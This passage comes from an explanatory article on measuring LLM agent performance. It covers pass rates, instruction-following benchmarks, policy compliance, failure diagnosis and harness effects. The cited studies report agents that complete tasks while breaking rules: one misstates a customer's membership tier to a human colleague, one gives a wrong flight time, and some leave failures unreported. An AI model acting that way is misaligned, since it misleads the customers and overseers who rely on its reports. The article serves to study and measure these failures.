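| Q tries to highlight the database books but misses one | 4 of 5 | yes | 83% |
| R never tries to highlight anything | 4 of 5 | yes | 83% |

With the original five checks, P gets a perfect subtask score even though it did something the user had forbidden. The sixth check lowers P's score, but P, Q and R then all score the same, although one broke a prohibition, one made a mistake and one ignored a request. It is clearer to report separately whether the agent obeyed the prohibition, which can be checked by comparing the other sheets with the original file.

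Instructions about the order of steps, scope and when to ask cause similar problems. The bookseller may want to see the duplicate orders before the agent deletes them, but the final workbook is the same whether or not the agent showed them. If the agent renames columns that nobody mentioned, all five subtasks can still pass. An agent that stops to ask whether a book on Microsoft Access counts as a database book may score lower than one that guesses, because the highlighting is still missing when the trial ends.

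*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tests agents on projects in which the user requests steps out of order, cancels some and has others redone. An agent can go wrong by leaving out a step, repeating a finished one, carrying out a cancelled one, starting one too early, doing one nobody requested, or refusing to redo one. Of these errors, only leaving out a step is sure to lower a count of completed steps.

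Agents also broke rules that they had evidently read. In one run, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking for it to be redone. The agent, based on Qwen3-235B, noted that its checklist already marked the step as done, but carried it out again. When the model didn't reason before each turn, it handled 38% of projects without any violation or omission using only the conversation, 55% with an accurate checklist, and 98% when software blocked forbidden actions. These differences were much smaller when the model reasoned before each turn.

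### What each metric can show

| Metric | What it can show about instructions | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Execution success rate | whether the agent uses its tools in the required format | whether the user wanted the action or had forbidden it |
| End-to-end pass rate | whether the agent met every instruction in the success condition | which instruction it broke, and why |
| Subtask pass rate | which requested changes are missing or wrong | why they are missing, and any rule that is not on the checklist |

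The execution success rate misses the most common ways of disobeying instructions about tools. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, examined 50 tool errors from each of four models. In most of them, the model used a prohibited tool or failed to use a required one. Only the less common errors, wrong tool names and wrong arguments, usually make a call fail.

### "Did not try" and "tried and failed"

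The transcript can help to explain a failed subtask. For each one, the evaluator looks for an action that was meant to complete it:

| In the transcript | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| no action and no mention of the subtask | the agent missed or forgot it |
| the subtask is in the plan, but no action follows | the agent lost track of it or ran out of steps |
| the agent says that it can't or won't do it | a reported limitation or a refusal |
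| an action fails and the agent gives up | the agent tried but lacked the skill or a working tool |
| an action runs but the result is wrong | the agent tried but made a mistake or misunderstood the request |

If every completed subtask also counts as attempted, the subtask pass rate is the product of two shares:

$$\frac{\text{completed}}{\text{requested}}=\frac{\text{attempted}}{\text{requested}}\times\frac{\text{completed}}{\text{attempted}}$$

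Suppose two agents each highlight the right books in 10 of 20 trials. One tries in every trial and succeeds in half of them (100% × 50%). The other tries in only 10 trials and succeeds in all 10 (50% × 100%). Both have a 50% subtask pass rate, but the first needs to get better at identifying the books and the second needs to stop skipping the request.

An agent may skip a subtask because it decided the subtask was impossible, without saying so, so a missing attempt doesn't prove that it overlooked the instruction. A better test is to give the agent only the failed subtask, with a fresh copy of the workbook. If it fails to highlight the right books in 8 of 10 full trials but in only 1 of 10 trials of the subtask alone, it has the skill, and something about the longer task causes most of the failures. If it fails in 8 of 10 trials both ways, probably either it lacks the skill or the request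 is unclear.

Qi and colleagues did a similar experiment with rules that apply only under a condition, such as including a keyword if the output exceeds 100 words. When a model broke such a rule, they told it to follow the rule unconditionally. In over 30% of cases the model then succeeded, which suggests that it had been able to follow the rule but hadn't recognised that the rule applied. The simpler wording may also have helped, though.

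### Accuracy per instruction and per prompt

Tests of instruction following in ordinary text have the same two kinds of score. IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, has 541 prompts with one to three instructions each, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) explains that a small program checks each type of instruction. If prompt i has m instructions and the model follows d of them, the two scores for N prompts are

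$$\text{accuracy per instruction}=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i m_i}\qquad\qquad \text{accuracy per prompt}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[d_i=m_i]$$

IFEval's instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy correspond to the pooled subtask pass rate and the end-to-end pass rate, so the same limits apply. IFEval has about 1.5 instructions per prompt, so a model that follows 87% of the instructions must get at least 1 − 1.5 × 0.13, or about 80%, of prompts completely right. With ten instructions per prompt, a model could follow 87% of the instructions and get no prompt completely right.

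Most of these instructions take little skill, so failing one is better evidence that a model doesn't follow instructions than failing a spreadsheet subtask is. But some are hard to carry out. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on one instruction at a time. The model always added a title or avoided commas when told to, but it met a specific character count only 62% of the time. Those misses may well come from a lack of skill rather than from ignoring the instruction.

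*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 models to write business reports containing between 10 and 500 specified words. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test about a year later and found that models had become about ten times better at it. Even at 99.9% accuracy per word, only 61% of reports would contain all 500 words if errors were independent (0.999⁵⁰⁰).

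Jaroslawicz and colleagues also separated omissions of required words from near misses, such as "accountable" in place of "accountability". This is similar to distinguishing "did not try" from "tried and failed". When 500 words were required, Llama 4 Scout made about 35 omissions for every near miss, while o3 and o4-mini had more near misses relative to omissions.

The instructions in *AGENTIF* are closer to what agents receive in practice. Qi and colleagues took them from 50 real agent applications, and they average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval but followed 58.5% of the constraints in AGENTIF, and it followed every constraint in 26.4% of prompts. If the constraints were independent and equally hard, it would follow every constraint in about 0.2% of prompts (0.585^11.9). Failures therefore cluster in certain prompts, as they do with subtasks. The gap also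 arises because prompts differ in how many constraints they contain and the score leaves out conditional rules that don't apply. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the test grades their responses rather than completed tasks.

### Rules about how to do the work

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) added rules to 358 software tasks for coding agents. A rule might limit which files the agent can edit, require it to reproduce a bug before fixing it, or ask it to report the commands it ran. Each task has about eight rules, plus checks on how they relate, such as whether the agent followed them in the right order.

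The best of the 19 agents tested, Claude Opus 4.8 with the Cline harness, completed 43.6% of tasks and followed 70.1% of the individual rules. It passed every check on only 19.0% of tasks. So on at least 24.6% of all tasks (43.6 − 19.0), it completed the task but broke a rule or failed a check on how the rules relate.

These two rates don't show how often the agent both completed the task and passed every check. We can calculate this for some other agents, because Zhu, Lei and colleagues report compliance separately for completed and failed tasks. GPT-5.4 with the OpenCode harness completed 36.3% of tasks and passed every check on 13.8% of those, or 5.0% of all tasks. It passed every check on 10.1% of the tasks it failed, so completing a task is only weak evidence that the agent followed the rules.

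A language model assigned a cause to each of 20,726 failures. It attributed 38.2% to the agent not noticing a rule, 21.9% to the agent giving a rule low priority, and only 5.2% to a lack of ability. These labels are guesses based on the rule and the grader's explanation, but the low share for ability is plausible because most agents that can fix a bug can also list the commands they ran. Evaluators who want to measure instruction following could therefore add a few rules that are easy to follow and check.

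Ordering rules were the hardest type of relation, with an average pass rate of 46.7%. They are also hard to grade. Unlike people, the model judge sometimes accepted two steps in the wrong order as long as both took place.

The score for passing every check can also be unfair to an agent that did what the user wanted. Some tasks contain two conflicting rules and specify which one has priority. An agent that correctly breaks the lower-priority rule still fails the check for that rule, so it can't pass every check on the task.

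Where a rule appears can also affect how well agents follow it. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) found that over several turns, coding agents followed rules in a project's policy file better than rules in the user's messages. The agents also had more trouble following a rule that replaced an earlier one than following an additional rule. If the bookseller first asks for yellow highlighting and later for green, a test that uses only the final request would miss this difficulty.

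### Successes reached by breaking rules

Customer-service agents can leave the database in the right state after breaking company policy or misleading the customer. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often this happens on tau-bench's retail and airline tasks. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, with four trials per task and GPT-4.1 playing the customer.

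They kept tau-bench's pass or fail result but also had GPT-5 read each transcript, the company's policy and the expected solution. A success counted under their stricter rule only if it passed six more checks:

- the agent's actions followed the policy
- what it told the customer about the policy was true
- it did what it claimed to have done
- it reported prices, dates and other data correctly
- it respected the customer's wishes
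- it answered the customer's questions.

The stricter score multiplies the original result by the results of these six checks, each 1 or 0, so one violation cancels the pass.

| Tasks and model | Success rate: original → strict | Successes with a violation | pass^4: original → strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 27% | 58% → 24% |
| Shop, Kimi | 61% → 27% | 56% | 31% → 4% |
| Shop, Mistral | 68% → 16% | 76% | 46% → 3% |
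| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% → 44% | 27% | 44% → 18% |
| Airline, Kimi | 48% → 30% | 38% | 28% → 6% |
| Airline, Mistral | 40% → 9% | 78% | 18% → 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes contained a violation. No model completed more than 24% of tasks in all four trials without a violation. Counting only successes without a violation also moved Mistral from ahead of Kimi to behind it on the shop tasks.

In one airline trial, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, but described her as a Gold member when it handed the case to a human colleague. The trial passed because GPT-5 had looked up the profile and the database was unchanged, although the colleague might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to. In another trial, Kimi booked the correct flight but told the customer it left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m.

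Not all of these violations are failures to follow instructions. Mistral sometimes miscalculated prices, possibly because it was bad at arithmetic rather than because it ignored the instructions. The stricter score measures whether the service was acceptable, which depends on accuracy as well as following instructions.

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. It may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, which could exaggerate its advantage over the other two models. However, it also had the highest success rate under the original scoring, which it did not judge. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and rejected seven of the flags. With those seven removed, the share of successes with a violation falls to about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral. They reviewed only flagged successes, so their review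 does not measure how many violations the judge missed.

Some violations came from flaws in the benchmark. In one trial, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered the customer a new booking instead. The simulated customer accepted in a message that also ended the conversation, so the agent could not make the booking. The judge recorded a broken promise. The original grader passed the trial, but it would have failed the agent for making the booking, because the reference solution did not allow any change to the database. In four of Mistral's flagged successes, the judge also marked the agent down for not taking an action after the simulator had ended the conversation.

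### Completion under policy

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, combined completion and compliance in a measure called completion under policy (CuP). Their 375 tasks take place in business web applications and come with 3,057 policies. These require the agent, for example, to ask before deleting a record, stay out of financial reports, avoid inventing data, and ask the user for missing information. For task t,

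$$\text{CuP}_t=C_t\times\mathbf{1}[V_t=0]$$

where C is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and V is the number of policy violations. CuP for the benchmark is the average over all tasks. A partial version gives credit if the agent passes at least one of the task's success checks without breaking a policy. This isn't a share of subtasks, because passing one check counts as much as passing four. A "risk ratio" divides the number of violations of each type by the number of policies of that type.

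The three agents tested, all based on GPT-4o, completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without violating a policy (the CuP score). About 38% of completed tasks involved a violation. CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active policy to 7.1% on those with the most. Each agent had three attempts per task, and these scores are based on its best result. The agents succeeded without violations in all three attempts on only 2–5% of tasks.

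| Agent | Completed | Completed without a violation | Share of completions without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

WebVoyager looks the most compliant in the last column because, according to Levy and colleagues, it rarely got far enough into a task for many of the policies to apply. For example, an agent that never reaches the "Delete" button can't break the rule about asking before using it. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test for coding agents, therefore lets the grader mark a rule as "not applicable" as well as passed or failed. Evaluators can then calculate compliance from only the cases where the agent could have broken the rule.

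### Should a violation cancel a pass?

If an agent breaks a rule the user stated, there is a strong case for not counting the task as passed. The bookseller who said not to change the other sheets did not get what they asked for, even if all five changes are correct. A developer who selects agents by completion alone may favour those that break rules to finish more tasks. If violations only lowered an average, an agent could make up for deleting customer records by completing more tasks. Levy and colleagues argue that an agent should have a high CuP as well as a high completion rate before it is deployed.

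But cancelling a pass for any violation treats all violations alike. In *ANCHOR*, forgetting one item in a report lowers the strict score as much as breaking an interface that other programs depend on. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their stricter score and suggest weighting violations by risk. A combined score also falls as the evaluator adds rules, even if the agent's behavior doesn't change, and it doesn't show whether the agent needs to get better at the task or at following rules.

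A combined score can also hide serious violations in failed trials. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks:

| Agent | Completed, no violation | Completed, violation | Failed, no violation | Failed, violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Y | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

Agents X and Y both have a completion rate of 60% and a CuP of 50%, but X breaks a rule in 10 trials and Y in 50. CuP doesn't penalize violations in failed trials, so if Y fails a task, its score is the same whether or not it also deletes the customer list.

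A violation should cancel the pass if the user explicitly forbade the action or the harm is hard to undo. The evaluator can report minor breaches separately, such as an incomplete summary, but should decide which rules count as minor before seeing the results. Publishing all four counts in the table would let readers calculate CuP and the total number of trials with a violation.

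## Using the three numbers to find faults and compare agents

A low end-to-end pass rate doesn't show a developer what to fix, but comparing it with the other two rates narrows the search.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High execution, low subtask pass | the code runs but does the wrong thing, or the grader looks in the wrong place | open several failed workbooks and compare them with the grader's verdicts |
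| High subtask pass, low end-to-end pass | most tasks contain the same hard subtask, the agent damages other parts of the file, or one check is too strict | for each check, count the trials in which it was the only one to fail |
| Low execution, good pass rate among runs that executed | crashes, broken tools or tight limits, or only the easy tasks ran to the end | sort the errors by type, fix the most common one and rerun the crashed tasks |
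| All three high, users dissatisfied | the success condition omits something users want, their tasks are harder, or results vary between runs | ask users to review work that passed, then repeat trials on their own requests |

The pattern in the third row can lead readers to overestimate the benefit of fixing crashes. Suppose half of an agent's runs execute and 80% of those pass, for a pass rate of 40%. Fixing every crash would double the pass rate to 80% only if the crashed tasks were no harder than the rest. If the agent passed only 30% of the crashed tasks, the pass rate would rise to 55%.

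### Removing parts of SheetAgent

An ablation removes one component of a system to see what it contributes. Chen and colleagues ablated two components of SheetAgent, using GPT-3.5 on the SheetRM tasks. The Informer queries the workbook, and the Retriever looks up code examples when the agent's code raises an error. The last column of the table is the pass rate divided by the execution rate.

| Version | Execution | Subtasks completed | Tasks passed | Correct among executed |
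|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.4% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 34% |
| No Informer | 95.3% | 65.8% | 13.2% | 14% |
| No Retriever | 84.2% | 63.7% | 19.9% | 24% |
| Neither | 88.6% | 57.5% | 11.4% | 13% |

Without the Informer, the execution rate rose by 2.9 points, which could be chance, but the pass rate fell by 18 points, which is far too much to be chance. A developer who watched only for errors might have removed the Informer as unnecessary. Code can run without errors on the wrong rows, so a lower pass rate without a lower execution rate suggests that the agent doesn't know enough about the sheet's contents.

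The 4-point fall in the subtask rate means about 20 more failed subtasks per 100 tasks, while 18 more tasks failed per 100. This suggests that nearly every added subtask failure made a task fail that would otherwise have passed. These are net changes, so only a comparison of individual tasks could confirm this.

Removing the Retriever added 0.31 failed subtasks per task but raised the share of failed tasks by only 11 percentage points, so there were nearly three extra failed subtasks for each extra failed task. This may be because a crash often causes several subtasks to fail, or because many of the new failures occurred in tasks the agent would have failed anyway.

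Crashes explain only part of the Retriever's effect. If the share correct among executed runs had stayed at 34%, the pass rate would have fallen to about 28% (84.2% × 34%). It fell to 19.9%, so about three-quarters of the loss came from runs that finished without an unhandled error but were wrong. Perhaps an agent without examples removes errors by simplifying its code until it runs but no longer does what the user asked.

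After the Informer was removed, removing the Retriever as well lowered the end-to-end pass rate by only 1.8 points but the subtask pass rate by 8.3. The Retriever would seem almost useless in that version if we looked only at the end-to-end pass rate, which was already so low that it had little room to fall. When an agent rarely finishes a task, the subtask pass rate is a better measure of whether a component helps.

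### Finding where a run went wrong

Averages don't show which trials failed, so the evaluator should first cross-tabulate execution and pass by trial. Suppose an agent attempts the bookseller's workbook task 100 times:

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unhandled error | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Unhandled error | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The 35 trials that failed without an error are silent failures, and the evaluator has to open their workbooks to understand them. The 20 trials that crashed and failed have error messages. In the 5 trials that passed despite an error, the program may have crashed after saving the finished workbook. The evaluator can't work out these counts from the two rates alone, because an execution rate of 75% and a pass rate of 45% are compatible with anywhere from 30 to 55 silent failures.

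The next step is to record the first failed subtask in each trial. In this task, the pivot table needs the correct orders and revenue, and the chart needs the correct pivot table. The highlighting doesn't affect the pivot table or the chart.

| Subtask | Trials in which it failed | Trials in which it was the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 4 | 4 |
| Add revenue | 6 | 6 |
| Highlight database books | 25 | 25 |
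| Build pivot table | 22 | 12 |
| Draw chart | 30 | 8 |

The highlighting is a better place to start than the chart. It failed in 25 trials, none of which had another fault, so fixing it could raise the pass rate from 45% to 70%. The chart failed most often, in 30 trials, but the pivot table was already wrong in 22 of them, so better chart code would add at most 8 percentage points.

An agent can fail the same task for different reasons. On one airline task in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, the agent kept failing to cancel an old reservation. In one trial it had not looked up the details of the existing ticket. In another it made up a price above the real cost, which kept it from making the new booking and led to three further errors. Adding the errors found this way to the agents' instructions improved some scores by 8–10% at best.

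To find the mistake itself, the evaluator can look for the decisive step, which *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose correction alone turns the failure into a success. If the agent repeats a flawed strategy, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) likewise attributes the failure to the step that introduced the strategy. A run may have no decisive step, though. If the agent highlights the wrong rows and also draws the wrong chart, the task still fails when only one mistake is corrected. The subtask pass rate would rise, so it can show the effect of a correction that leaves the end-to-end pass rate unchanged.

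Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test such corrections by experiment. They restore the exact state before a suspected step, replace one action and let the same agent continue five times. As a control, they do the same with the original action, because a second try can succeed by luck. If four continuations succeed after the correction and one succeeds after the original action, they credit the correction with a gain of 60 percentage points, not 80.

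Thirteen models diagnosed 62 failed runs from a simulated shop's back office, averaging 66 steps each. The corrections proposed by Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring model, raised success by 51.3 points, but the differences between models could be due to chance. There were five failures that no model repaired. When a strong model had to correct the last step instead of choosing which step to correct, its result fell by 17.1 points, so the fault often lies in an earlier step.

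The method needs an environment that the evaluator can restore exactly, which rules out most live websites. Canale and Soulis selected runs that failed consistently, so their results don't cover occasional failures. The step where a correction works may also come after the original mistake. For the workbook, a simpler version is to give the agent a file with the first three changes already made correctly and ask for the pivot table and chart. If it succeeds, the fault probably lies in the earlier steps or in the length of the full task.

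### Supplying a correct plan

An agent may fail because its plan is wrong or because it can't carry out a good plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* separates these causes by giving agents human plans for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the opening hours of the nearest shop. The tasks came from an existing dataset in which experts had marked the essential steps. GPT-5 nano turned those steps into plans of about three steps, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand.

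With human plans, an agent based on GPT-5 nano completed every step in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded at 29.2% and 17.3%. Even the best of the three failed nearly two-thirds of the tasks with a plan that people had checked. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is "low-level execution", by which they mean choosing the right clicks and entries, not running without errors.

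The transcripts show that about 34% of the GPT-5 nano agent's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its jumps to a web address led to pages that did not exist. When the agent had to describe each action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it picked an action from a numbered list. A developer can fix this kind of fault without changing the model.

Planning still made a difference. The agent did worse with its own plans in ordinary language than with human plans, although plans in a formal planning language closed most of the gap. Letting it revise its plan once after exploring the site also raised its success rate. The three models are small and cheap, and stronger ones may have different weaknesses. GPT-5 nano also judged the results, and it agreed with the researchers on 43 of 50 final verdicts and 41 of 50 verdicts on single steps. With that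 much disagreement, the two-point gap between plan completion and task success means little.

Carrying out plans better helps agents more on some tasks than on others. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), replacing a general-purpose executor with ones built for particular kinds of plan raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, success rose only from 36% to 44%.

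### Conditions of a fair comparison

To compare two models fairly, an evaluator has to use the same harness, step budget, retry rule, tasks and grader version for both.

Changing the harness can affect a score more than many model upgrades do. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

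Small tests can exaggerate the effect of a harness. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a different harness setting lowered GPT-4o's success on 15 tasks from 66.7% to 40.0%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 73.3% to 86.7% on an identical rerun. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) suggest that a minimal harness suits frontier models best, because Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.3% with one and 62.2% with Claude Code. That is a difference of five out of 82 tasks. An evaluator should first rerun an unchanged agent to see how large a difference chance alone can produce.

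The harness sometimes also changes how models rank. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules. A Qwen model ranked first with one harness (93.6% of cases correct) and last with another (82.1%), although the models' confidence intervals overlap. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code kept the same order in three harness settings. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between rankings from different harnesses ranged from 0.15 on a web benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. It recommends using several harnesses when comparing the models themselves. Someone choosing a finished product should instead compare each agent in the harness it comes with.

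Agents with the same step budget may not get the same number of actions, because some can take several actions in one step. Evaluators should therefore also limit or report tokens, time and cost. The retry rule can matter just as much. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task will pass 75% of them if the harness lets it start again once after a failure.

Both agents must also attempt the same tasks. If a run stops early, a whole group of tasks may be missing. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial score can then be close to the final score and still lead to the wrong choice between two agents.

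Changing the grader can also change which agent ranks first. On the multi-turn tasks in *Bank-World* (2026), Anthropic's Opus had the highest average partial credit when OpenAI's Sol graded the work. When Opus graded it, Google's Gemini led by 0.571 to 0.566. These differences are too small to establish a winner, but they would still change the top of a leaderboard. Opus had the most full passes under both graders. Program-based graders can also distort rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that incomplete tests had put 24% of the top 50 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in the wrong position.

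### What a report should state

Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design. A report on an agent evaluation should state at least:

- the model, harness and tool versions, and the model's settings
- the limits on steps, tokens and time, and the rule for retries
- how errors, time-outs, refusals and server faults affect each rate
- the version of the task set, and any tasks left out
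- the version of the grader, and its rates of false passes and false fails
- the number of trials per task, with a margin of error for each rate
- how the evaluator weighted and averaged the subtasks
- the scores of a do-nothing agent and a simple baseline.

Publishing the results of every trial is even better, because readers can then build the cross-tabulation and compare agents task by task. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, also records failures on the model provider's side separately, which makes it easier to see whether a server fault affected the comparison.

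### When the ranking depends on the metric

Chen and colleagues also tested three weaker systems on SheetRM, each of which ranks first among the three on a different metric:

| System | Execution | Subtasks completed | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SheetCopilot, GPT-3.5 | **68.1%** | 16.2% | 0% |
| SheetCopilot, GPT-4 | 52.7% | **30.7%** | 2.2% |
| Generated VBA code, GPT-3.5 | 56.2% | 14.5% | **2.8%** |

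With GPT-3.5, SheetCopilot crashed less often than with GPT-4 but finished no tasks. The VBA baseline passed nine of the 317 tasks and SheetCopilot with GPT-4 passed seven, a difference too small to show that the baseline is better. SheetCopilot with GPT-4 has a much clearer lead in subtasks, completing about twice as many as either of the others. That makes it the most promising of the three to develop further, although none is useful to someone who needs finished workbooks. SheetAgent with o1 beats all three on every metric, so the choice of metric doesn't matter in that comparison.

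### Which metric should lead

Debugging should start with the subtask pass rate, reported separately for each subtask. The execution rate helps separate crashes from silent failures, and the end-to-end pass rate shows whether a fix leads the agent to complete more tasks.

The end-to-end pass rate on the user's own tasks should normally be the first criterion for choosing a model, but it can't separate candidates that all score close to zero. Khanal and colleagues use a weighted subtask score as the main metric when repeated full success is near zero.

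Cost can separate models with similar pass rates. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), three runs tied at 81.26%, and across all runs with known prices, the cost per success ranged from $0.006 for GPT-4.1 Nano to $0.416 for Claude Opus 5. But cost per success leaves out the cost of dealing with failures afterward. Suppose model X passes 60% of tasks at $0.50 per attempt, and model Y passes 50% at $0.05. Y costs far less per success ($0.10 against $0.83), but if redoing each failed task takes $10 worth of a person's time, the average total is $4.50 per task with X and $5.05 with Y. Y is cheaper overall only if redoing a failed task costs less than $4.50.

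Before deploying an agent unattended, the evaluator should look first at pass^k, counting a trial as passed only if it also follows the user's rules, because nobody will be there to check or finish the work. The number of unreported failures matters too. Suppose one agent fails 50 of 1,000 tasks and reports none of them, while another fails 100 and reports 90. The first leaves 50 faulty results for users to discover and the second leaves 10, so the second may be the safer choice even though its pass rate is five points lower.
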